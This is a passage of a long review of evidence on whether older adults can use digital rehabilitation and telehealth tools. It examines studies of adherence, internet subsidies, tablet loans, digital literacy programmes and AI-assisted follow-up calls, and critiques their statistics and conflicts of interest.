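*Managing Musculoskeletal Pain in Older Adults Through a Digital Care Solution* (Areias, Janela and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence against the idea that older people give up on digital rehabilitation. The study covered 12,082 Americans with long-lasting muscle or joint pain who started a home programme sold by Sword Health. The programme lasted up to 12 weeks and combined exercise, education and cognitive behavioural therapy. A tablet gave feedback on each movement, using motion sensors or its camera, and a physical therapist adjusted the exercises.

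| | Aged 44 or under | Aged 45–64 | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who started | 4,629 | 6,726 | 727 |
| Asked for technical help | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Average sessions a week | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Average total exercise time | 321 minutes | 474 minutes | 699 minutes |
| Average fall in pain, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 2.4 points | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |

People aged 65 or over had 2.4 times the odds of completing the programme compared with the youngest group (95% interval 1.97 to 2.92). They performed slightly fewer of their movements correctly at first, but caught up with the middle-aged group by the twentieth session. The differences in pain relief between the age groups were small enough to be due to chance.

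These older patients were atypical. They made up only 6% of those who started, their average age was 67, and 79% had jobs. Given how little their ages varied, at most about one in seven could have been 75 or over. All were insured through their own or a relative's employer, whereas most older Americans rely on Medicare. They also applied through a website, which would have put off many people who dislike technology before the researchers could count them.

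Sword Health removed other barriers by supplying a tablet with the app already installed, lending a Wi-Fi hotspot to anyone without internet, and providing technical support throughout. In terms of the formula, nearly everyone in the study was connected and had been offered the tool. The high completion rate is good evidence about the last step for people in their late sixties who have that support, but it is little evidence about a woman of 80 who has just had a hip replacement and owns an old phone.

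Sword Health employed the lead author, while several co-authors worked at universities and hospitals. The company has an interest in showing that older customers do well. This doesn't invalidate the adherence figures, which came from session records, but independent researchers should repeat the analysis. *Older Adult Use and Outcomes in a Digital Musculoskeletal (MSK) Program* (Wang, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) has a similar conflict of interest, since its lead author was director of clinical research at another vendor, Hinge Health.

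The evidence on pain is weaker than the evidence on adherence because there was no control group. People tend to join a programme when their pain is bad, and some would have improved without it. Areias and colleagues also report that 62% of the oldest group had a worthwhile reduction in pain, but that figure is based on only 387 people (241 of whom improved), about half of the 727 who started.

### Results by neighbourhood deprivation

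The same programme provides some of the few available results by neighbourhood deprivation. Areias, Molinos and colleagues (2023), in *The potential of a multimodal digital care program in addressing healthcare inequities*, grouped participants by the deprivation score of their postal area, which combines measures such as income, education, housing and transport. The data came from the same project and period as the study of older adults, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

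| Deprivation of neighbourhood | Number who started | Dropped out | Median number of sessions | Average fall in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 3,666 | 22.1% | 23 | 2.0 points |
| Second lowest | 2,903 | 23.1% | 22 | 2.1 points |
| Middle | 2,398 | 26.7% | 20 | 2.1 points |
| Second highest | 1,874 | 27.9% | 19 | 2.1 points |
| Highest | 1,221 | 28.9% | 17 | 2.1 points |

People in the most deprived areas dropped out more often and did about a quarter fewer sessions, but their pain fell by the same amount. The estimates of pain relief cover everyone who started, so the researchers inferred later scores for people who stopped reporting them. Under the harsher assumption that people who dropped out gained nothing and those who finished gained the amounts in the table, the average fall would be 1.6 points in the least deprived areas and 1.5 in the most deprived, still a very small difference.

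Participants from the most deprived areas also started with more pain and regained more of their ability to work and carry out daily activities. The programme may have helped them more, or they may have had more room to recover naturally. Without a control group, there is no way to separate the two.

The equal results support König and colleagues' finding that inequality arises mainly at uptake. Once a company had supplied equipment, an internet connection and a therapist, deprivation made only a modest difference to who finished. However, three times as many participants came from the least deprived neighbourhoods as from the most deprived. Some of that difference may reflect who has employer insurance, but the paper does not give the number of eligible people in each kind of neighbourhood, so it is unclear how much.

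Some people in deprived postal areas are not poor. In the most deprived category, 92% of participants had a job and 48% had a university degree. Their average age was 46, and only 12% were over 60. The study therefore has no separate result for older people on low incomes, the group most at risk of digital exclusion.

### AI-assisted clinics in southern China

*AI-assisted hierarchical primary care and health equity among older adults* (Cheng and Jia, 2026) tests this more directly in older people. The researchers surveyed 420 patients aged 60 or over (average age about 70) at eight primary care institutions in Guangdong province. Four of the institutions had used AI for at least six months to guide patients to the right service, send follow-up reminders, warn staff of risks or support referrals. The researchers matched each of these with a similar institution without such a system. The patients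 had long-term conditions, mainly high blood pressure and diabetes, and only 11% were living with the effects of a stroke.

At the institutions with AI, 72% of patients said their blood pressure or blood sugar was under control, compared with 60% at the others. After adjusting for age, income, health and other differences, Cheng and Jia estimated an odds ratio of 1.69 (95% interval 1.12 to 2.56). The main comparison included all patients at the AI institutions, even the 21% who said they had not used any AI service. This makes the comparison more useful than a study of users alone, because it allows for some of the losses in the formula.

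The apparent benefit was larger in poorer and less educated patients.

| Group | Odds ratio for disease control, AI against no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 2.02 | 1.15 to 3.57 |
| High income | 1.32 | 0.70 to 2.50 |
| Primary school or less | 1.96 | 1.12 to 3.45 |
| Senior high school or above | 1.29 | 0.67 to 2.49 |
| Low digital literacy | 1.54 | 0.95 to 2.49 |
| High digital literacy | 1.84 | 1.10 to 3.08 |

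If the income estimates were exactly right, AI could narrow the gap considerably. Suppose that without AI, 50% of low-income patients and 70% of high-income patients had their condition under control. With AI, the odds ratios imply shares of 67% and 76%, which would cut the gap from 20 percentage points to about 9.

But the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the benefit differed by income. Cheng and Jia give a p-value of 0.041 for the difference. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The published odds ratios and intervals do not seem to support so low a value:

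z = (ln 2.02 − ln 1.32) ÷ √(0.29² + 0.32²) ≈ 1.0

Here *ln* is the natural logarithm, and 0.29 and 0.32 are the standard errors (measures of imprecision) implied by the two intervals. A z of 1.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3. The same calculation gives a similar p-value for education, compared with the published 0.048. It almost exactly reproduces the published p-value of 0.48 for the comparison between rural and urban patients. Cheng and Jia may have used a different model for income and education, but until they explain the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence that AI helped poorer patients more.

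Selection is a problem here as well. The researchers recruited people who had just attended an appointment or picked up medicine, so they missed anyone who had lost touch with the clinic. They also excluded people with severe cognitive or communication problems. The institutions had not adopted AI at random, and the adopters may have had better managers or keener staff. Each group had only four institutions, so one unusually good clinic could account for much of the difference. Patients reported their own disease control, because the clinical records were too incomplete to check it.

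Both authors work at Guangdong Medical University, not at a company that sells the software. They do not claim that AI caused the better results, and they warn that Guangdong has better networks and technical support than many poorer provinces.

Interviews with 48 staff and managers suggest that nurses helped the service reach people with few digital skills. Patients brought their phones to the clinic, where nurses read and explained the reminders. One manager said that for people who cannot use a smartphone, "the technology still has to go through us." Another interviewee warned that a risk alert "may just stay in the system" if nobody is assigned to check it. Any benefit to poorer patients may therefore have come from the software, the nurses or both, and a hospital that bought only the software could get a different result.

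### Which factor weighs most

The formula needs a separate share for each step, but no survey of older people leaving hospital provides them all. *Telehealth Use and Modality Choice Among US Adults* (Bolbocean, Hayes and Bogulski, 2026) instead uses a 2022 national survey of 6,252 adults of all ages to estimate how much different factors contributed to who used telehealth. In the year before the survey, 27% had a video visit, 12% used only the telephone and 61% used neither.

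Their method starts with R², the share of the variation between people that a statistical model accounts for. Factors overlap, since richer people tend to have better internet, so the amount credited to each depends on which enters the model first. A Shapley decomposition deals with this by averaging over every possible order. With two factors, the credit for the first is:

credit for internet = ½ × [R²(internet alone) + R²(both) − R²(income alone)]

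Suppose internet alone explains 6% of the variation, income alone explains 5%, and both together explain 8%. Internet then gets credit for 4.5 percentage points and income for 3.5, which add up to 8.

| Factor | Share of explained variation: any telehealth or none | Share of explained variation: video or telephone only |
|---|---|---|
| Region of the country | 20% | 14% |
| Use of health apps, online health searches and ease with numbers | 17% | 15% |
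| Health and disability | 16% | 7% |
| Age, sex, race and marital status | 12% | 4% |
| Devices and internet | 8% | 25% |
| Income, education and employment | 8% | 23% |
| Other factors | 19% | 12% |

The large region people lived in, such as New England or the Pacific states, mattered most for whether they used telehealth at all. Whether they lived in a city, suburb or rural area accounted for only 3% of the explained variation in telehealth use. Devices and internet mattered most for whether people had a video visit instead of a telephone call, but accounted for about 1% of the explained variation between having telephone visits and having no telehealth. A camera-based exercise app probably has similar requirements to a video visit, while a voice assistant that calls a landline is closer to a telephone visit.

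However, the models explained only 12% of the variation in telehealth use and 8% of the variation between video and telephone. Devices and internet therefore accounted for about 2% of all the variation in who had video. The unexplained variation came from things the survey did not capture, possibly including whether a doctor had offered a remote visit. In the invented example, Group B lost more than two-thirds of its remaining patients at that step.

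A barrier that explains little of the variation in use can still exclude some people completely. Suppose 5% of people have no telephone and never use telehealth, while 40% of everyone else does. Lack of a telephone would explain only about 3% of the variation because it affects so few people, even though it stops all of them from using telehealth. A decomposition of the variation is therefore a poor guide to the barriers facing a small group, such as housebound people over 80.

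It also can't show what would happen if someone removed a barrier. People who used health apps were 18 percentage points more likely to have used telehealth, but installing an app on a patient's phone would not necessarily make her accept a video visit. Both may result from an interest in technology or from having a doctor who encourages it. Disabled people were 22 points more likely to use telehealth than others, presumably because they needed more care. If poorer people are sicker, they could therefore have unmet need even when they use telehealth as much as richer people do.

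### When digital care replaces the clinic

In all the examples so far, patients who cannot use the tool keep whatever care they had before. That changes if a health service closes a clinic to pay for an app. Suppose half of the patients in each group used to attend, and each gained 10 points, for an average of 5 points in both groups. The service now offers every patient an app that works exactly as well as the clinic for those who use it. With the shares for connection, ability and continuing from the first example:

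Group A: 0.90 × 0.80 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 10 = 5.0 points

Group B: 0.68 × 0.50 × 1.00 × 0.70 × 10 = 2.4 points

Group A is no worse off on average, but Group B has lost more than half its benefit. The two groups had gained equally, and now there is a 2.6-point gap between them. This happened even though the service offered the app to everyone and a trial might correctly have found it non-inferior to the clinic.

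Even if a clinic stays open, it may have fewer appointments for people who telephone or come in person if staff spend more of their day answering online requests. *A systematic review of international performance indicators and metrics*, which covers general practice, warns that electronic consultations could reduce access for patients without digital technology. None of the four studies of service changes in the review reported whether the change had reduced inequalities.

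A patient who can use the app today may also lose her internet connection later. In a November 2024 survey by the National Lifeline Association, cited by Bolbocean and colleagues, 36% of people who had received a federal internet subsidy said they could not continue telehealth, rehabilitation or remote monitoring without it. A patient who loses access needs a clinic to return to, and a hospital that has let its therapists go cannot quickly rehire them.

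The harm in the example would not appear in the app's records, because users in both groups would still gain the full 10 points. To detect it, the hospital would have to measure recovery in everyone it discharged, including those who never logged in, and compare richer and poorer patients before and after the clinic closed.

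## Programmes that supply connections, devices and help

Governments, charities and health services have tried to remove these barriers by paying part of people's internet bills, building networks, lending tablets and teaching people to use them. Few organisers had patients recovering at home in mind, and researchers have rarely measured recovery. They have more often measured whether people went online, had a video visit or felt less lonely.

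### A subsidy for internet bills

The largest American programme to make home internet affordable was the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), which began in December 2021. It took $30 a month off a low-income household's internet bill, or $75 on tribal lands and in some high-cost rural areas. A household could also get $100 towards a computer or tablet if it paid between $10 and $50 itself. More than 23 million households used the discount before the $14.2 billion budget ran out and the programme ended on June 1, 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year Without the Affordable Connectivity Program* (2025). AARP's *Internet Costs Burden Many Households on Tight Budgets* reports that people aged 50 or over headed nearly two in five of these households, but gives no separate figure for those over 65.

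Only about half of the roughly 50 million eligible households signed up. An economist quoted in KFF Health News' *End of internet subsidies for low-income households threatens telehealth access* (2024) said many people had never heard of the programme. Some health services therefore enrolled their own patients. A non-profit founded by Alister Martin, an emergency doctor in Boston, helped 1,154 patients at health centres in Boston and Houston join.

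In a December 2023 survey by federal regulators, 22% of households receiving the ACP discount said they had had no internet service before. For the other 78%, the discount mainly made an existing connection cheaper, although it may have kept some of them from losing it. The discount could make a large difference to an older person who had been offline. Phyllis Jackson, a 78-year-old who lives near Pittsburgh, had neither a computer nor the internet at home before the ACP, and came to use both for medical care. She said that losing the $30 discount would force her to choose between the internet and her medication, which cost about the same.

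In the same federal survey, 72% of recipients said they used the subsidised connection to schedule or attend health appointments. That figure includes people who went online only to book a clinic visit, many of whom could have done so before the subsidy.

### Did the subsidy increase telehealth use?

After the ACP ended, the National Lifeline Association, which represents companies that sell subsidised phone and internet service, surveyed former recipients. In the January 2025 survey, 36% said they had stopped using telehealth, Broadband Breakfast reports. The association's chairman called on Congress to restore the funding.

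The figure is hard to reconcile with other estimates. If 36% of all 23 million households had stopped using telehealth, the total would be about 8 million, but the consultancy Brattle Group estimates that only 5 million cut off their internet. Some people may have given up video visits after switching to a cheaper, slower plan, or the worst-affected people may have been the most likely to answer the survey. In Bolbocean and colleagues' account of what seems to be the same survey, the 36% said only that they could not continue telehealth without the subsidy, not that they had stopped.

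Ogbo-Gebhardt (2025) looked for the effect in the National Health Interview Survey, which questions a new sample of Americans each year, and found no evidence that the ACP changed telehealth use. The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who qualified for the subsidy with the change among people who did not:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

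Suppose telehealth use fell from 35% to 30% among eligible adults as the pandemic eased, and from 40% to 33% among everyone else. Use fell by 2 percentage points less among eligible adults, so the estimated effect of the subsidy is a 2-point increase. This is correct only if use would have fallen equally in both groups without the ACP. If better-off people went back to their clinics faster for some other reason, the estimate would overstate the subsidy's effect.

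The method can also miss a real effect, because it averages over everybody who was eligible, including people who never enrolled and people who were already online. Suppose half of eligible households enrolled, 22% of those were newly connected, and telehealth use rose by 20 points among the newly connected:

average change = 0.50 × 0.22 × 20 = 2.2 points

The first and last of these figures are assumptions. The 20 points are generous, since Urbanski and colleagues found that the whole gap in telehealth use between home-care recipients with and without internet access was close to that. Enrolment also took time to build up. At the end of 2022, 15.4 million households were enrolled, about 30% of those eligible, and that level of enrolment would reduce the average change to 1.3 points.

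Changes this small are difficult to detect. If a survey had 5,000 people in each of the two groups, both before and after, and about 35% of them used telehealth, then:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(4 × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 5,000) = 2.6 points

Such a study would miss a true effect of 2.2 points about six times in ten. With 20,000 people in each group, the margin would be 1.3 points, and the study would usually detect an effect of 2.2 points but still miss one of 1.3 points about half the time.

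Two further problems could hide an effect. Some households had a similar subsidy from an earlier pandemic programme, so they may already have been online in the "before" period. If telephone appointments count as telehealth, switching a patient from telephone to video would not change the total.

Still, the result is evidence against a very large effect. If telehealth use had risen by 20 percentage points among everyone who enrolled, the average among eligible people would have risen by about 10 points, which a national survey should detect. The ACP may well have helped a minority of newly connected people to see a doctor by video while barely changing overall telehealth use. The study covered adults of all ages, so the effect on older patients may differ.

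A small survey in poor neighbourhoods of Houston, New York and Los Angeles also found no link between the Affordable Connectivity Program and telehealth use (Adepoju, Dang and colleagues, 2025, *Examining the affordable connectivity program and telehealth use*). Community groups gave out more than 1,000 questionnaires between April and August 2023, some on paper so that people without technology could answer, and the team analysed 213 complete replies.

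| Knowledge of the ACP | Number of people | Had used telehealth in the past year | Had had a video visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 44 | 39% | 32% |
| Had heard of it but not enrolled | 88 | 34% | 43% |
| Had never heard of it | 81 | 52% | 53% |

On these figures, people who had enrolled were less likely to have had a video visit than people who had never heard of the programme. The subsidy is unlikely to have caused this difference. People who sign up for help with their bills may be poorer, and the researchers found no significant association between enrolment and video visits after adjusting for income, education, age, sex and race.

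With only 44 enrolled people, the 39% could easily be 14 points too high or too low, so the survey could not have detected an effect of a few points. Some answers were inconsistent, with 56% reporting a telephone consultation but only 42% saying they had used telehealth. The questionnaire was only in English, and some respondents may have received the discount without knowing what it was called.

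The survey is better evidence of how few people a well-funded programme can reach. In neighbourhoods with many low-income households, 38% of respondents had never heard of the ACP more than a year after it began. Of the 48 respondents aged 65 or over, only 11 had had a video visit.

### Staying online without the discount

Brattle Group says 5 million households gave up their internet, about 22% of those that had used the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP). The same share had no internet before they enrolled, but these were not necessarily the same households.

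After the ACP ended, AARP interviewed 12 former recipients aged 50 and over, in nine states, in May and June 2025. Most had kept their internet service by delaying other bills or negotiating a discount, and the two who cancelled soon reconnected. But the services coordinator at an older people's housing development in Albuquerque, New Mexico, said that fewer than half of the 42 residents who had internet through the ACP still had it. The people AARP interviewed relied on the internet for banking, shopping and gig work. Someone who used it mainly for video calls with grandchildren might find it easier to give up, and would then have no connection at home after a hospital stay.

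States have begun to offer replacements for the ACP. New York, where nearly 1.8 million households had lost the benefit, passed a law requiring internet companies to offer a $15 monthly plan to people who qualify. At $180 a year, such a plan would take 1.3% of the average resident's income at 2Life Communities near Boston, compared with almost 9% for service at the national median price. The law costs the state little because the companies absorb the discount. Their trade groups have asked the federal Department of Justice to override such laws, but the Supreme Court has so far declined to intervene.

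New Mexico pays for its discounts from a state fund for rural telephone and internet service. The programme opened on December 1, 2026, and an estimated 27,000 households can receive discounts from January 1, 2027 (Keith (2026), in *New Mexico Launches State Broadband Affordability Program*). AARP, which supported the law, puts the money available at $55 million. If all of those households received $30 a month, as under the ACP, the discounts would cost about $9.7 million a year. It is not yet known how many older people will join or whether they will use more telehealth, but because the programme is new, the state could find out by recording who had no internet before they enrolled.

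### Grants to build networks

Discounts on internet service don't help people whose homes no provider can connect. The federal government is addressing this mainly through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), to which Congress gave $42 billion in 2021. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the programme and pays states to get networks built.

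Five years later, most of the construction remains to be done. The NTIA had approved every state's plan by late August 2026, but New Mexico signed its first agreement under the programme only in October, to connect thousands of homes, businesses and public institutions in the north of the state (Krishnan (2026), in *New Mexico Signs First Federal BEAD Broadband Agreement*). The programme therefore has no results to evaluate, for health or anything else. The completed networks will help only the small minority of unconnected households that cannot buy a connection where they live.

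About $21 billion of the $42 billion remains unspent. Arielle Roth, the head of the NTIA, credits the saving to the Trump administration's decision to favour the cheapest technology over fibre (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). In September 2026 the NTIA said it would spend part of the money on homes and businesses that the earlier plans had missed, for example because the federal coverage maps were wrong. States received lists of these places in early November, at the start of a nine-month process for awarding grants (Neenan, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*, 2026), so a patient at one of these addresses who has a hip operation in early 2027 will need another connection.

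States and members of Congress have pressed the NTIA to say whether the rest of the BEAD money can pay for anything besides construction. At listening sessions in spring 2026, participants proposed spending it on digital literacy, devices and help with bills. One senator wants to include technology for farms. Roth told a House hearing in June that guidance would come "this summer", as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. In early September, the agency said the guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of that month, six senators from both parties wrote to ask for it again (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

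A discount of $30 a month for 23 million households comes to about $8.3 billion a year, so the $21 billion at stake would pay for the ACP for roughly two and a half years. After that, the households would again face the full bill. A network lasts much longer, so it is reasonable to build first where there is none, but that is a weak reason to leave money unspent while people who live next to a cable cannot afford to use it.

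BEAD might also have helped older people outside their homes. However, AARP reports that new NTIA rules made some senior centres and adult day facilities ineligible, though Nebraska, Texas and several other states still included such centres in their plans.

### Federal money for skills and devices

In 2021 Congress also passed the $2.75 billion Digital Equity Act to teach digital skills and widen access. The money was meant to pay for computer classes, laptop and tablet loans, and digital navigators, who help people get connected, choose a device and learn to use it. In May 2025 President Trump declared the law unconstitutional because of what he called its racial preferences, and the NTIA halted the grants.

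The National Digital Inclusion Alliance sued after losing an award of nearly $26 million for digital navigators. In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that the president could not cancel a programme created by Congress, but that the government could not use race or ethnicity as a basis for awarding the money (Tribble, 2026, *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*). The alliance did not get its grant back and must reapply. The grant money was to go to more than a dozen organisations and tribes, including the Cherokee Nation and a community college in Oregon (The Express, 2026, *Rural communities in Pa. and elsewhere wait after mixed ruling*).

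The government plans to reopen only the $1.25 billion competitive grant fund, which StateScoop describes as one of three programmes under the Act. The lawsuit did not cover the separate grants to states (POTs and PANs, *Are Digital Equity Grants Back*). In late October the government told the judge it was on track to invite applications in December 2026 (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA ‘On Track’ for December Digital Equity Funding Round*). Applicants will then have to write proposals, wait for decisions and hire staff, so few older people are likely to meet a navigator paid for by this round until well into 2027.

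### Tablets on loan

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals and clinics, has lent tablets to patients for more than a decade. The tablets come with internet service. In 2020 the VA introduced a standard referral, the Digital Divide Consult, so that clinicians across the country could request a tablet in the same way (Ferguson, Van Campen and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration’s Digital Divide Consult for Tablet Distribution*).

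Tablet use is easier to measure than subsidy use because the VA knows who received a tablet and whether that person then had a video visit. *Overcoming Access Barriers for Veterans* compares the six months before the pandemic with the six months starting in March 2020.

| | March to September 2019 | March to September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans who received a tablet | 6,784 | 36,107 |
| Average age | 59 | 64 |
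| Had a history of unstable housing | 15% | 24% |
| Used video care within six months | 44% | 58% |

The VA sent out more than five times as many tablets in the second period, to people who were older and more often poorly housed, and a larger share of them used video. The pandemic probably accounts for much of the increase, since clinics were offering fewer appointments in person. Even then, about 15,000 recipients had no video visit within six months. The proportion who had one is close to that in the Miami clinic for frail veterans, where 19 of the 36 patients with a device and a connection completed a video visit.

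Among patients who had all received the same equipment, the oldest used video visits less. Yefimova, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Use of Video-Enabled Tablet for Virtual Care Among Older Veterans*, followed 16,385 patients who received an iPad from the VA between 2014 and 2019. About two-thirds of the younger patients had a video visit within six months, compared with half of the 503 patients over 85. The oldest group also averaged fewer visits, 1.8 compared with 3.

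Half is better than many people would expect at that age, but these patients had been screened first. According to *Mental Health Service Use, Suicide Behavior, and Emergency Department Visits*, a study of rural veterans during the pandemic, a clinician had to propose the tablet. The veteran had to lack a connected device, have trouble getting to a clinic, and be physically and mentally able to operate a tablet. That last rule prevents waste, but it excludes people who could have managed with a relative's help.

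None of these figures measures recovery. The study of rural veterans tracked mental health visits, emergency visits and suicidal behaviour, and the other two counted video visits. A video visit is also less demanding than 12 weeks of exercise in front of a camera. A hospital considering a loan scheme for recovery tools could reasonably guess at first that 50% to 60% of patients will use the tablet at least once, but the share who finish a programme could be much lower.

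### Classes and digital navigators

A tablet has no effect if it isn't used, which is a reason to teach people as well as equip them. The best trials of teaching measured loneliness. *Interventions to Reduce Loneliness in Community-Living Older Adults* pooled five randomised trials of internet training for people in their sixties and older. Those who had the training were less lonely than those who had none or did another activity, such as sewing or painting. The effect was small but fairly certain (standardised mean difference −0.22, 95% interval −0.30 to −0.14).

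In one of these trials, participants received a computer system designed for older people, an internet connection, online help and a training session. Because the trial tested these together, it cannot show how much the training added. *Digital Intergenerational Program to Reduce Loneliness and Social Isolation Among Older Adults* reviewed this programme and three others that gave people free devices. In one of them, a British scheme in Plymouth, loneliness fell more among people taught in groups than among those taught alone. But the scheme did not assign people at random, and those who choose a group may be more sociable to begin with. Participants in Plymouth also said it was important to learn from someone near their own age.

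For internet use itself, the strongest evidence comes from a controlled study in Chofu, a city in Tokyo. Organisers offered older residents smartphone classes and continuing support as part of a wider programme on wellbeing. According to *Effects of a Community-Based Multi-Component Intervention on Subjective Well-Being in Older Adults*, the share who went online more than once a day rose from 60.0% to 68.9%, while in the comparison group it slipped from 51.3% to 50.3%. The difference-in-differences is:

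(68.9 − 60.0) − (50.3 − 51.3) = 9.9 points

That is a sizeable gain, but the group offered the classes was more active online from the start, so its members may have been keener and might have pulled further ahead anyway. Most of them were also already daily users, and people who had never owned a smartphone could gain more or learn very little.

Studies of American programmes for poorer older people have weaker designs. Kim and Maxwell (2025), in *Building Digital Literacy In The Older Adult North Nashville Community*, gave 40 people from two senior centres a free tablet and an eight-week course, with weekly help from student nurses. Afterwards, participants found 17 tasks easier. *Digital Literacy Training for Low-Income Older Adults Through Undergraduate Community-Engaged Learning* describes a similar project taught by college students. Participants' skills improved and they had tried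 more things online. Neither project had a comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from owning a tablet for two months or from getting used to the questionnaire.

For many recovery tools, the most important skill is using a health service's own software, such as an online portal where patients can see test results, book appointments and write to their doctors. One-to-one teaching seems to help. *Feasibility and Effectiveness of an Urgent Care–Community Partnership to Reduce Disparities* reports that it has more evidence behind it than other ways of getting disadvantaged patients to use a portal.

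A group in San Francisco built a practice version of the portal the city's public health system uses, in English, Spanish and Chinese. Its layout is identical to the real one, so patients don't have to adapt instructions written for another hospital's portal. The organisers told Generations, a journal on ageing, that almost none of the participants had ever heard of a portal, but many could do basic tasks after 45 minutes with a navigator. They gave no figures for how many still used the portal months later.

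A randomised trial now planned or under way should provide better evidence. In *Achieving Chronic Care Equity by Leveraging the Telehealth Ecosystem (ACCTIVATE)*, researchers will count how often patients log in to their portal in each three-month period, and record whether they take their medicine, keep appointments and have video visits. The team measures digital literacy with five questions, on devices, internet access, skill, help and language. A hospital could ask the same questions before discharge, while there is still time to act on the answers.

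### Telehealth stations in senior centres

Some patients may never have a good connection at home. In Tennessee, a non-profit called the Enterprise Center has put telehealth stations in the senior centres of nine counties around Chattanooga since 2021. Staff teach people how to set passwords and fix a camera or microphone, and local clinicians come in to demonstrate their own software. Rural residents can use the stations to see a specialist by video instead of driving 45 minutes into the city.

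A station supplies the connection, the device and the helper together, and one machine can serve many people. It suits a follow-up appointment with a surgeon, but not a tool that needs daily exercise or hourly readings, and someone who has just come home with a new hip cannot easily get to it. Privacy is also limited, since patients may have to describe a wound or their bowel movements in a building full of people they know.

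The only results in Generations are the organisers' accounts. Its author, who works for an institute that promotes community-owned broadband, presents the project as a success. Generations gives no count of completed visits or of patients whose health improved.

### What the help costs

Nobody has published a cost per recovering patient for these programmes, but a rough comparison is possible for a 12-week course of rehabilitation. A $30 subsidy costs $90 over three monthly bills. If only 22% of the households are newly connected, the cost of each new connection is:

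$90 ÷ 0.22 = $409

The other households also benefit, because they have $90 more to spend on food or medicine. But a health service that wants to reach offline patients pays much less if it can identify them first.

In an example with invented prices, a hospital buys a tablet for $300, lends it to ten patients in turn for 12 weeks each, and pays $20 a month for mobile data. Each loan costs $30 for the tablet and $60 for data, which is also $90. If 58% of the patients use the tablet for video, as in the VA during the pandemic, the cost is about $155 for each patient who does. These figures leave out cleaning, postage, repairs and unreturned tablets. The comparison also makes the loan look better value than it is, because a subsidised connection serves everyone in the household and can continue after the 12 weeks.

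Teaching may add little to the cost. If a navigator's time costs $40 an hour, a 45-minute session costs $30. If the session raised the share of patients who use the tablet from 58% to 80%, the cost per user would fall from $155 to $150. Several sessions or a home visit would cost more. No trial has yet measured how much a navigator raises the use of a recovery tool.

Temporary funding harms some of these arrangements less than others. A patient recovering from a knee replacement may need a tablet for only three months and loses nothing by returning it to the hospital on time. Someone with heart failure who sends in her weight every morning needs a connection for years. In Tennessee, a grant let older people take mobile hotspots home. When the hotspots expired, many went back to the senior centre to get online. Some called rural internet companies to ask for their own service, but it either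 did not reach their house or cost too much.

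## Designing tools that demand less of the patient

An expired hotspot would not have mattered to the older people in Tennessee if their health tools had worked offline. Developers can often redesign a tool to work with the connection, phone and abilities a patient already has, but the simpler version usually gives the therapist less information.

### Text messages

A text message needs a mobile signal but no data plan, so it can reach patients with basic phones. *Initiation of a novel text messaging system* examines automated messages that encouraged patients to exercise after a knee or hip replacement, explained how to manage pain and described what to expect. Patients who received the messages stopped taking opioid painkillers earlier than patients in conventional care. More of the conventional group had hip replacements, which are usually easier to recover from than knee replacements.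 This should have favoured conventional care, so it is unlikely to explain the result, although the groups may have differed in other ways.

Messages may also save staff time. The same paper cites research in which phone calls in the first week after a joint replacement took more than 11 minutes per patient. That is more than 55 hours a year at a hospital that replaces 300 joints annually, though messages could replace only the simpler calls.

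*Efficacy of Short Message Service Text Messaging Interventions for Postoperative Pain Management* reviewed 11 studies, four of them on knee or hip surgery. In seven of the 11, the main purpose was to monitor pain. Text messages suit this task well because the patient can reply with a single number from 0 to 10. But a patient can't show a therapist how she walks by text, describing a wound on a small keypad is slow, and texts don't help someone who can't read the screen.

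### AI telephone calls

AI voice calls work on landlines as well as mobiles and can reach many people quickly. By 2019, a system at a Beijing hospital could make hundreds of follow-up calls a day to orthopaedic surgery patients, according to *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients*.

Not everyone answers, though. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta used AI calls to collect blood pressure readings from 2,000 older adults with high blood pressure, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* reports. Over ten weeks the system reached 85% of them. Of those, 67% completed the call and 60% took a valid reading during it:

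completed a call = 0.85 × 0.67 = 57% of all patients

gave a valid reading = 0.85 × 0.60 = 51% of all patients

These patients also needed a blood pressure cuff at home. Following up on a missed call about long-term blood pressure can usually wait, but a patient who does not answer in the week after an operation may be in trouble, so staff should try to reach her.

*Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ba, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a smartphone system for heart patients in China. Patients were eligible only if they or a caregiver could use a smartphone. The system included automated voice calls, but only about half of the 5,498 calls connected. After three months, 45% of patients with the system had reached their blood pressure target, compared with 35% in usual care. The trial does not show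 how much the calls contributed.

Participation was higher in *Automated Daily Phone Surveys in Older Adults*, where 82% of participants kept up with the surveys. But the people who enrolled were younger, richer and better educated than those in the same long-running study who did not enroll. Age also affected whether participants completed the surveys, so the rate would probably be lower among people in their eighties.

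Evidence that AI calls improve recovery is still limited. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial in patients with an irregular heartbeat who had gone home from Westmead Hospital in Sydney. In the trial, 82 patients were due to receive seven automated calls each, with advice and questions about symptoms, and 21 had usual care. If three attempts to call a patient failed, the system sent an online survey instead. On average, patients completed four of the seven calls or surveys. Their quality of life improved by 2.1 points more on a 100-point scale than that of patients in usual care, but the 95% interval ran from −7.8 to 12.0, so the trial does not show whether the calls helped.

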